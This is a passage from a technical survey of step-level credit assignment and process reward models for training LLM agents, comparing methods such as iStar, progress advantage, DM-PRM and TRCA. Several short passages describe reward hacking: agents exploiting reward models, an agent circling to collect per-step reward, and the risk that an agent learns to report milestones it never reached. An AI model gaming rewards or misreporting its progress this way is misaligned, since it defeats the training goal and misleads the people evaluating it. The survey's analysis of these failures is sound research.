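$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$$

where β is a positive constant. Training raises this score for successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of all the agent's steps and all the environment's responses. The responses to a given history are equally likely whichever model is acting, so they cancel, and the logarithm turns the rest into a sum:

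$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is what the agent writes at step $t$ and $h_t$ is everything before it. Each term is the implicit reward of one step.

Suppose a shopping agent clicks on size M. The trained model gives this step a log-probability of −0.5 (61%) and the reference model gives it −1.5 (22%). The reward is β times the difference between the log-probabilities, so with β = 0.05 it is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the reward would be −0.05. Scoring an attempt takes one pass through each model and no extra rollouts.

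### Free scores in mathematics

The idea of using this split as a general process reward model comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Rafailov and colleagues had already shown something similar for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that compares a better answer with a worse one. Yuan and colleagues proved that the split works with any loss function, and gave a meaning to the running total after t steps:

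$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid h_i)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(\tau)/\beta} \,\middle|\, a_1,\dots,a_t\right]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the final scores the solution would get if the reference model completed it many times. Monte Carlo rollouts estimate a similar quantity by generating these completions.

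The average is weighted towards the best continuation, though. If half the continuations score 1 and half score 0, the ordinary average is 0.5, while this formula gives 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. The result always lies between Math-Shepherd's soft label, which is the ordinary average, and its hard label, which is the best case. The equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the probabilities of all continuations add up to one. It therefore averages the scores that the reward model assigns, and how well those scores match real outcomes depends on the training.

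Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. The team trained reward models on these solutions and used them to choose among up to 64 candidate answers to test problems, rating each answer by its lowest-scoring step. The DPO version averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd retrained on the same data. A version trained on single solutions marked right or wrong reached 48.4%, and collecting Math-Shepherd's labels and training on them took almost 39 times as much computation. The choice of loss mattered, since one of the four the team tried reached only 45.7%.

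Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO version again, this time on Math-Shepherd's step labels. This did not improve average accuracy, which went from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general, because these labels were noisy and a different training method might have made better use of them.

Another of their results fits less well with the idea that an implicit reward shows what a better model would do. It suggests that a model can be good at telling right solutions from wrong ones without being good at writing correct solutions. The reward model is still a language model, so it can also solve problems. The DPO version was the best at choosing answers, but it solved only 25.8% of the test problems on its own, compared with 45.2% before training.

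### Updating the reward model along with the agent

A reward model trained once becomes less reliable as the agent starts to take actions that were rare in the training data. PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, addresses this by training the implicit reward model and the policy together. The only labels the reward model needs for each update are the outcomes of the new batch of attempts. PRIME gives every token its own reward, and its loss requires each outcome to be either a success or a failure.

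Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the approach to agents. Their method, iStar, pairs successful attempts at a task with failed ones and trains the reward model with the DPO loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-)\big)$$

where τ⁺ is the successful attempt, τ⁻ is the failed one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The reference model is the agent's own previous snapshot, so it moves as training proceeds. Each step receives a single reward for its reasoning and action together.

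The program standardises the outcome rewards across the group, as GRPO does, to get an advantage $A^E$ for the attempt. It separately standardises the implicit rewards of all the steps in the group to get a step advantage $A^S$, and adds the two:

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \alpha A^S(a_t)$$

with α setting the weight of the second part. GiGPO compares a step only with others from the same state, whereas iStar compares it with every step in the group.

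The team tested iStar with 7-billion-parameter models in WebShop and VisualSokoban, an image-based version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They combined it with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Method | WebShop success | WebShop score | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.1% | 89.3 | 85.6% |
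| RLOO | 77.4% | 87.6 | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | 91.3 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 91.2 | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 93.6 | 91.7% |

Adding iStar to RLOO raised success by 9.1 percentage points in WebShop and 5.4 in VisualSokoban. iStar's lead over GiGPO is convincing in VisualSokoban. In WebShop the lead is only 2.4 points and could be due to chance, since the standard deviations over three training runs are 2.8 for iStar and 3.9 for GiGPO. All the WebShop figures are also high, perhaps because Liu and colleagues report each method's best validation result during training. GiGPO reached 84.1% here, but 72.8% to 78.4% in the experiments with 7-billion-parameter models described earlier.

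iStar should be most useful where GiGPO cannot work, as in SOTOPIA, a set of social scenarios in which two agents with private goals talk to each other. GPT-4o rates how well each agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. The same state hardly ever occurs twice, and the outcome isn't simply success or failure, so neither GiGPO nor PRIME applies. iStar treats any conversation that scores above 6 as successful. It improved modestly on GRPO in the hard scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.92 with GRPO and 8.06 with iStar when it talked to a copy of itself, and 6.68 and 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues describe these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 of a point, or about 2% and 7%.

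A further experiment, with one training run per variant, changed parts of the method.

| Variant | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome rewards only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step rewards added to the outcome before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| A separate reward for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

The third row is the closest to PRIME. Liu and colleagues argue that token rewards are too fine-grained for long attempts and add noise, and PRIME's validation results did fluctuate sharply late in training. They explain the second row by arguing that final success should control the credit for each step. That doesn't fit their formula well, because $A^E + \alpha A^S$ can give a step in a failed attempt a positive advantage. A difference in scale seems a more likely explanation to me. Implicit rewards can be tiny compared with a success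 reward, and standardising them separately keeps the success reward from dominating.

Before standardisation, rewarding an agent with the log ratio between the reward model and the agent's own snapshot also pushes it, on average, towards imitating the reward model. Yuan and colleagues found that such a model can be a poor problem-solver, so using the step rewards alone would be risky. In iStar, the outcome advantage and the constant retraining of the reward model presumably limit this risk.

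### When the environment responds unpredictably

Many released models have already gone through reinforcement learning that rewards them for good results and penalises them for drifting from a reference model. The quantity that such training maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, argue that the two models left over from this process can score an agent's steps without training any reward model. The older justification for doing so assumes a predictable environment. If π* is the best policy for the objective above and V* is its value function, the reward for a step is

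$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

When each action has only one possible result, the last term is the value of the next state. Each value is then subtracted in one step and added in the next, so the values cancel over the attempt. When the result is random, a step subtracts the average value of the states that might have followed, while the next step adds the value of the state that actually did. The difference between these two values is due to chance and remains in the total.

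In the earlier example of the lucky refresh of the sold-out jacket's page, the leftover is 0.85. No ratio of the agent's probabilities can account for this jump, because the shop's stock caused it, not the agent's choice.

Oh and colleagues respond by estimating the advantage of each action instead of its reward. In a given state, the best policy maximises the expected value of $Q^*(s,a)$ minus the penalty. The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with Q:

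$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

$Q^*$ already averages over everything the environment might do next, so randomness causes no difficulty. Oh and colleagues call the result the *progress advantage*.

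Suppose the reference model is equally likely to open jacket A, with a Q-value of 0.8, and jacket B, with a Q-value of 0.2, and that β = 0.5. The best policy opens A 77% of the time and B 23% of the time. The formula gives +0.21 for A and −0.39 for B, and subtracting $V^*$, which is 0.585, from the two Q-values gives the same numbers. (This is not quite the usual advantage. The policy's average Q-value is 0.661, and $V^*$ is lower because it includes the cost of moving away from the reference model.)

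Like the advantages discussed earlier, an exact progress advantage is a shaped version of the original reward. This ratio therefore preserves the best policy, whereas most rewards that depend on the action can change it.

### Choosing attempts and predicting success

Oh and colleagues used progress advantage to score finished attempts, not to train agents. In their main test, an agent made eight attempts at each task, and they used the score to choose which one to keep. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, with its base model as the reference. Besides WebShop, the benchmarks cover multi-turn tool calls (BFCL), office and banking tasks (AgentDojo), and conversations with airline customers (τ²-bench).

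| Benchmark | Average of eight attempts | One attempt without random sampling | Attempt with the best progress advantage | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| WebShop | 26.4% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| AgentDojo | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| τ²-bench Airline | 64.8% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Average | 54.7% | 54.6% | 62.1% | 67.5% |

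The last column shows the score a perfect selector would reach, so progress advantage achieved more than half of the possible improvement over picking an attempt at random. With Gemma4-4B, it raised the average from 33.1% to 38.8%, while a perfect selector would reach 45.4%. ThinkPRM-14B, a process reward model trained on mathematical reasoning, barely improved on random choice with either model. But progress advantage's gains came mostly from WebShop and the airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, a single attempt in which the model always wrote its most likely next token did at least as well, with an eighth of the compute.

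On WebShop, the team compared progress advantage with their own reproduction of AgentPRM, Xi and colleagues' restart-free method, which they trained on 8,000 attempts in the store. The Qwen2.5-7B attempts that AgentPRM picked succeeded on 33 of 100 tasks, and those that progress advantage picked succeeded on 35. Progress advantage reached 38 when the team trained the agent in the store with GRPO and used the model from before that training as the reference. Differences of two or three tasks are too small to rank the methods, but progress advantage did about as well as AgentPRM without training a separate scoring model.

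A second test used AUROC to measure how well the score predicted success in customer-service conversations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Scoring method, averaged over four agents | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Progress advantage | 0.781 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 0.644 | 0.818 |
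| ThinkPRM-14B | 0.520 | 0.591 |

The airline result rests on only 50 tasks, and one of the agents solved just 12% of them. For that agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96, and Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general. How much of this prediction comes from judging individual steps is also doubtful. In the airline tasks, the scores of successful and failed attempts differed from the start. An advantage is supposed to exclude how hard the situation is, so an early gap between attempts at different tasks may mean the score partly reflects task difficulty. The best-of-eight test avoids this problem because it compares attempts at the same task.

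### How well the assumptions hold

The proof requires a policy that is optimal for its penalised objective. Real training stops well short of that optimum, and the developer may have chosen an objective that has little to do with the task of booking flights. If the objective included human preferences, the scores still depend indirectly on human labels, even though nobody labelled this task.

Some popular training methods have no explicit penalty and only clip the size of each change. To cover these methods, Oh and colleagues prove that two models stay close if the ratio of their probabilities stays close to one for every action. But in practice, clipping only limits the change from the latest snapshot, so many small changes can still move the model far from where it began. Staying close to the reference also doesn't make a policy optimal.

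The choice of reference model also matters. The ratio contains almost no signal if the reference is too similar to the agent, and mostly reflects general differences in style if the two are too different. Developers rarely release intermediate versions, so Oh and colleagues used the base model for most families, even though the final model has usually had supervised training as well as reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, they could use a version from just before reinforcement learning, but the results were not clearly better.

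They also blended the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and its base model to create references at intermediate distances. A blending method designed to reduce interference between the models improved the prediction of success over a wide range of mixtures, but simple averaging mostly made it worse. So whether an intermediate reference helps depends on more than its distance.

The reference model appears to matter for agents. Across eight tests of predicting success, the ratio had an average AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.679 for the agent's probabilities alone and 0.695 for the reference model's alone. In one airline conversation, the agent correctly looked up a booking before refusing to cancel it. The agent assigned low probabilities to the tool calls, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences, but the reference model assigned even lower ones, so the ratio gave the calls positive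 scores. In mathematics, by contrast, Yuan and colleagues could leave out the reference model without losing accuracy.

The largest reservation is about combining token scores into a score for the attempt. The formula scores each token, and the user must choose whether to take the mean, minimum, maximum or last value, first within each step and then across steps. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations and reported the best one for each setting, which favours their method. With one rule for all settings, the method's average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.50 to 2.44 in the best-of-eight test, but it stayed first. In predicting success, its rank fell from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the Claude judge and slightly ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12. Even these fixed rules were chosen using the same test results, so a team with a new task and no labelled outcomes would probably get somewhat worse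 results.

### Comparing a model with a better-informed copy of itself

The two sets of probabilities can also come from one model that reads two prompts, one with a hint about how to solve the task and one without. If the hint makes an action more likely, it supports that action. TASPO, the method in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, uses this comparison to compute a positive weight for each turn, then multiplies the turn's advantage by that weight.

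After a group of attempts, a large general model reads the successful ones and extracts advice, such as what the task requires and which actions must come first. For each attempt, it keeps only advice that other successful attempts support and that applies to what happened in this one. The agent's model then computes the probability of each executed action twice, with the advice in its prompt and without it. The program limits each token's change in log-probability to between −2 and +2, averages the changes over the action, and subtracts the attempt's mean to get a score $\hat d_t$. The weight of turn t is

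$$w_t = 1 + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(q_t - \bar q), \qquad q_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{sign}(A)\,\hat d_t}{0.5}\right)$$

where A is the attempt's outcome advantage, $\bar q$ is the mean of $q_t$ over the attempt, and ε = 0.4 keeps every weight between 0.6 and 1.4. The sign of A matters because a larger weight makes a negative advantage worse. In a failed attempt, well-supported actions must therefore get smaller weights.

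In the WikiHow attempt that ended with a thumb-down, all five steps had an advantage of −0.58. Suppose that, with the advice, the first four steps score +0.3 each and the mistaken thumb-down scores −1.2. The weights are then 0.94 for the good steps and 1.24 for the mistake, which changes their advantages to −0.54 and −0.72. The mistake now receives the largest penalty, but good steps such as the search are still penalized almost as much as before. SCPO and iStar can reverse the sign of a good step's advantage, which corrects more of GRPO's error but does more damage when the step score is wrong.

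| Model | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, TASPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, TASPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.2% | 86.3% | 63.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1% | 66.5% | 43.0% | 64.8% |

These are large gains for such conservative adjustments, except in WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, where the competing method SDAR reached 82.8%. The paper notes that the origin of its main results still needs a final check. It also lists identical WebShop and question-answering figures for one competing method at two model sizes, which looks like a copying error, so comparisons with other methods need some caution.

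Experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld help explain the gains. Showing the model a random successful attempt gave 79.2%, and showing it the most similar one gave 81.1%, so advice that fits the attempt adds several points. Weighting each token separately gave 79.7%, compared with 86.3% for whole actions, in line with what Liu and colleagues found for iStar. Training the model to imitate its better-informed copy directly, without an outcome reward, gave only 28.1%. The change in probability is evidently useful for dividing credit but unreliable as a training objective on its own.

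*GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the better-informed copy the correct answer instead of advice, and looks for places where the agent's words depart from what the copy would write. These departures often begin at words such as "but" or "therefore", where the reasoning changes direction. Once the agent has made a mistake, the words that follow look normal again because they are consistent with it. GEAR therefore applies the score from the start of a departure to the whole passage, which ends when the model's uncertainty rises sharply. Such passages receive less credit in successful attempts and more blame in failed ones. Li and colleagues report improvements of up to about 20% over GRPO on eight mathematics and tool-use benchmarks. The method needs a known answer for every training task.

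*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also reweights the outcome advantage, but uses citations instead of probabilities. Its search agent periodically summarises its work to save space, and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The method gives extra weight to a cited turn in a successful attempt, unless the agent cites a similar turn in failed attempts. It gives a larger penalty to turns that the agent cites repeatedly only in failed attempts. Without this comparison across attempts, the agent could collect extra credit by citing everything. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult multi-step searches, the method beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had 83 questions, so those leads are about seven and five questions.

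### Do the individual scores find the bad step?

In PRIME and iStar, training fits the total score of an attempt to its outcome, and nothing in the loss refers to a single step. Different sets of step scores can give the same sum, as with the step rewards that Jia and colleagues fitted to recorded totals. Liu and colleagues prove that their loss is equivalent to learning a step reward function from preferences between attempts, but this only means that the total is a sum of step scores, not that each score is right.

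Other attempts help narrow down which step caused a failure. Yuan and colleagues' equation shows that if the total scores were correct for every possible continuation, the step scores would follow from them. But an agent's training data include only a tiny fraction of those continuations. A reward model might therefore learn to recognise failure from the last page, or from phrases that struggling agents tend to write, and give a low score to the purchase when the mistake was choosing the wrong size five steps earlier.

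Liu and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that their step scores identify useful actions. During training, the average implicit reward rose before success did, and attempts became shorter. We would expect this if the scores identified useful actions, but a general preference for short, confident attempts could produce the same pattern.

Oh and colleagues tested the individual scores more directly. *Who&When* is a collection of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, each labelled with the step that contained the decisive error. They predicted that the error was in the step with the lowest score. On the attempts by hand-designed agent systems, progress advantage was about as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained for this purpose on 2,500 failed attempts with labelled steps. The task was difficult for all the methods, however, so matching AgenTracer doesn't mean finding most of the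 errors. With Gemma4-4B, averaging over the likeliest tokens sometimes located errors better than the exact ratio did, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

The test checks only whether the worst step in a failed attempt gets the lowest score. Training also requires that the good steps in that attempt get credit, which they don't get under GRPO, and the test doesn't check for this.

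## Asking a general model to judge each step

A model that can read the instruction and the agent's log can judge a step directly. In the WikiHow attempt that ended with a thumb-down, it could approve the first four steps and reject the fifth. It would need no successful attempt for comparison, no recurring state and no training on outcomes.

The designer of such a judge decides whether it reads a single step, a short window of steps or the whole attempt. The judge can answer a yes/no question, name the first mistake or check a list of rules. The reward is then either the probability it assigns to "yes" or a fixed value for each verdict. The designer also decides whether to show the judge how the attempt ended. The outcome helps it trace a failed purchase back to choosing the wrong size, but may also lead it to mark sensible steps as mistakes, such as opening the page for a jacket that turned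 out to be sold out.

### One yes/no question per step

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. The method, DM-PRM, sends Jev the task, the first observation and a log that lists every action and the response to it and ends with the outcome. For each step, the request includes a yes/no question about whether that step made progress, given the task and everything earlier in the log.

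The ALFWorld question lists what counts as progress: going to an unsearched place that could hold a needed object, picking up such an object, taking it where the task needs it, or using the right appliance on it. Repeated steps, pointless returns and irrelevant objects do not count. The reply is one probability $p$ per step, which the program turns into a credit $c$ and adds to the advantage from the existing training method:

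$$c = \frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}, \qquad A = A^{\text{RL}} + w\,c$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the task's eight attempts, and $w$ is a weight. The floor of 0.1 stops tiny differences between scores from producing large credits.

Suppose μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.20. Picking up the right object scores 0.75 and gets a credit of +3, while looking around the room scores 0.05 and gets −0.5. In a failed attempt with a GRPO advantage of −0.58 and $w = 1$, the totals are +2.42 and −1.08, so training now encourages the useful step. Each step gets credit only for its own score, so the credit is an auxiliary objective without the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

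Fan and colleagues added the credit to three methods, all with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

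DM-PRM beats GRPO by 23.7 points in seen rooms, 29.2 in unseen rooms and 13.1 in WebShop. Its gains over GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already compare steps, are much smaller. The GRPO baseline also scored about 12 points lower in both environments than Cheng and colleagues' did with a model of the same size. Part of that difference may come from the evaluation, since Fan and colleagues tested final models on separate episodes, while published figures usually come from validation during training. In WebShop, 91% of the usual validation goals also occur in training. On goals that don't occur in training, GRPO scored 69.2% and DM-PRM scored 77.0%, in a single run of each.

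The trained agents behave as the question describes. In ALFWorld, the agent trained using GRPO with DM-PRM went to new places in 37.5% of its steps and returned to old ones in 24.2%, compared with 23.7% and 47.6% for GiGPO's agent. The extra exploration is not always efficient. GiGPO solved 62.9% of seen tasks within ten steps, while GRPO with DM-PRM solved 53.4% and overtook GiGPO only when the agents had more steps.

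To test whether any plausible step score would work, the team ran a control experiment that replaced the judge with a simple rule. The rule gives 0 to a step that is invalid, has no effect or repeats an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to every other step. After 60 iterations, with one run per method, the agent trained on the rule solved 11.4% of the seen tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The agent trained on the rule increasingly looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects, because these actions count as having an effect and so score 1. With DM-PRM, such idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

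Although the log includes the outcome, the scores in ALFWorld mostly do not repeat it. The kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%, and actions without effect scored equally low in successes and failures. The WebShop question makes more use of the outcome, so the judge's role is closer to dividing a known result among the steps. The model is told to treat the product and options as correct if the purchase succeeded, and otherwise to work out which step went wrong. In two attempts at the same task, opening the product and buying it scored above 0.9 in the successful attempt and below 0.1 in the failed one.

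### A check before training

The same formula would have trained the WebShop agent to avoid buying. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge rightly gives most purchases a low score. Before the first update, purchases averaged 0.08, searches averaged 0.46, and the mean over all steps was 0.20. DM-PRM's formula therefore rewards searching and penalises buying, although no attempt can succeed without a purchase. In a pilot run, attempts ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations.

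Fan and colleagues solve this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind in the group. A kind combines the type of page with the type of action, such as opening a product from a results page. The standard deviation still comes from all the steps. Suppose it is 0.20 and the group contains these four steps, among others of different kinds:

| Step | Score | Credit against all steps | Credit against the same kind |
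|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a blue waterproof jacket | 0.56 | +1.80 | +0.50 |
| Searches for "jacket" | 0.36 | +0.80 | −0.50 |
| Buys the right jacket in size L instead of M | 0.13 | −0.35 | +0.25 |
| Buys a pair of trousers | 0.03 | −0.85 | −0.25 |

Comparing each step with all steps gives the vague search more credit than the nearly correct purchase. If searches are compared only with searches and purchases only with purchases, each step's credit reflects whether it is better or worse than the alternative, and the credits for each kind add up to zero. The outcome reward then has to teach the agent when to stop searching and buy.

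The program counts clicks that do nothing as the most common kind of action on their page. If they were a separate kind, it would compare them only with each other, and half of them might earn positive credit. A kind of action that occurs only once in a group gets no credit, because its score is also the mean it is compared with.

The check takes one iteration of scoring and tests whether the kinds of action that complete a task average below the overall mean. In ALFWorld they do not. Picking up objects averaged 0.37 and opening things 0.40, compared with 0.15 for all steps, so the simpler comparison works. Someone still has to know which actions complete a task and choose the weight $w$ carefully. At $w = 1$ the WebShop agent learned to buy late, so the team used 0.3.

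### Marking mistakes and milestones

A judge can also name the step where an attempt went wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, train agents to operate desktop software from screenshots. Their judge reads the whole sequence of screenshots and reports whether the attempt succeeded, where the first error occurred and where redundant steps began. A program converts the report into labels:

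- If the attempt succeeded without redundant steps, every step is positive.
- If it succeeded but redundant steps began at step *k*, only the steps before *k* are positive.
- If it failed, the steps before the first error are positive and the error is negative.

The third rule would label every step of the thumb-down attempt correctly. The second rule is cruder because one detour near the beginning of an attempt removes credit from every later step, including the steps that completed the task.

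Sun and colleagues use these labels to decide how to train on each step, rather than adding them to an advantage. For each step labeled positive, the agent proposes eight actions from the saved screenshot and history, and GRPO rewards those that resemble the approved action, such as a click near the same point. The program never executes the proposals, so the software doesn't have to return to an earlier state. A separate loss term discourages actions labeled as errors.

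How well this method works depends heavily on the judge. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B read all the screenshots from attempts at OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, only 20.0% of the attempts it accepted as successful had succeeded. The model was then fine-tuned on 860 attempts in the Chrome browser that GPT-4o had judged, keeping only judgments that agreed with the benchmark's own test of success. This raised its precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, to 73.9%, close to GPT-4o's 74.6%. These figures measure verdicts on whole attempts, but the step labels also depend on the judge correctly identifying the first error.

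Across five applications, training a separate agent for each raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 32.2%. Combining them into one agent and training it further raised the rate to 34.5%. Two earlier methods that learned a critic from the same judge's final verdicts both reached 21.8%. In the code editor VS Code, the agent started at 13.0% and fell to 11.6% when an untuned model ten times larger replaced the fine-tuned judge. With the fine-tuned judge, it reached 34.8% by learning only from steps the judge approved, and 37.7% by also learning from steps the judge marked as errors, so most of the gain came from the approved steps.

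Finding the first error does not necessarily require human or outcome labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, place a plus sign after each supposedly correct step of a mathematical solution and a minus sign after the first supposed error. They then read off the probabilities that a language model assigns to those signs. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

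$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a plus sign after three successive steps. The probability that the first error is at the third step is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, compared with 0.216 for no error, 0.18 for a first error at the second step and 0.1 for one at the first. The team scores several solutions in one prompt, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and trains a PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. On the hardest of four sets of labelled solutions, its F1 score was 39.8, compared with 26.6 for the same model judging each solution separately.

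In reinforcement learning, the unsupervised PRM was also harder to exploit than one the team had trained on human labels. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the supervised PRM's scores collapsed within 50 iterations, but training it on the unsupervised PRM's scores ran to the end. A more general 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit both PRMs. All of this evidence comes from mathematics. Agents can often recover from a first mistake, so it may not be the one that matters.

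Language models can label progress as well as mistakes. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) have a strong model read short windows of an agent's reasoning and actions and judge whether the agent is stuck and whether it has just completed a milestone. They repeat the labelling several times, discard cases where the labels disagree, and train two small classifiers on the rest. The classifiers detect when a cheap agent needs help or checking from a larger model. This cut costs by up to 74.6% with comparable success.

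Wei and colleagues do not use these scores as training rewards, although one could add reward for each milestone and subtract some when the agent is stuck. The classifiers receive only the agent's text, not the screenshots, so an agent trained on their scores could learn to report milestones it had not reached.

### Rules and reward code written in advance

A language model can also write the scoring rules once, before training, so that an ordinary program can judge the steps. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 write fifteen yes/no rules for each benchmark. Five detect useful new information, such as the location of an object the task needs; five detect completed operations, such as picking that object up; and five detect invalid or ineffective actions. For each task, a program fills in details such as the object's name and then checks every step against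 the rules. The rules do not use the outcome, which enters training separately as the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

The step reward has two parts. The first, with a weight of 0.2, rewards every useful rule that a step satisfies and penalizes invalid actions. The second, with a weight of 0.8, rewards a rule only the first time the agent satisfies it. Suppose each rule is worth 0.2. Picking up the right object for the first time earns 0.20, and doing it again earns 0.04. An agent that picked it up and put it down 25 times could collect 1.16 from that rule alone, unless one of the rules against ineffective actions applied to the repetition. But rewarding only new achievements lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%, so the repeated rewards apparently help more than they hurt.

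With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA reached 92.0% in ALFWorld and 78.4% in WebShop, compared with 91.7% and 75.5% for GraphGPO. Zhang and colleagues also report a 13.4-point lead over GiGPO in WebShop, but their GiGPO figure matches the one originally reported. Other teams later reported higher GiGPO figures, which would reduce the lead to two to five points.

These results suggest that the rule in the DM-PRM experiment failed because it rewarded any new effect, while TRCA's rules reward effects that the task needs. Writing rules like TRCA's requires an environment that provides a record of what happened in a form a program can check, such as a household simulator rather than a screenshot of an unfamiliar application.

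A language model can go further and write the whole reward function as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 in MiniGrid, a set of grid-world puzzles. In the refined version, a short training run tested each reward function, and the model used the results and a list of common mistakes to revise the function up to three times.

| Puzzle | No step reward | First version | Refined version | Written by hand |
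|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey, small | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey, large | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The code helped most on tasks where the agent hardly ever succeeded without it. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal, the agent already succeeded in most attempts without the code, and even the refined code did not improve on that. Step rewards can evidently do harm when the outcome alone provides enough signal.

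One reward function for the large DoorKey puzzle gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Other functions mixed up the action codes or relied on information that the environment did not provide. Success in this puzzle depended far more on the choice of function than on luck in training. Its standard deviation was 47.5 points across different functions and 0.3 points across repeated training runs with the same function.

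When the model revised its functions using only the test results, they averaged 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding the list of common mistakes raised this to 70.7%. When the model already had that list and a full description of the environment for its first version, the benefit of revision varied by model and puzzle, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Much of the improvement from revision may therefore come from better instructions, which a designer could supply at the start.

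### The case for judges, and the objections

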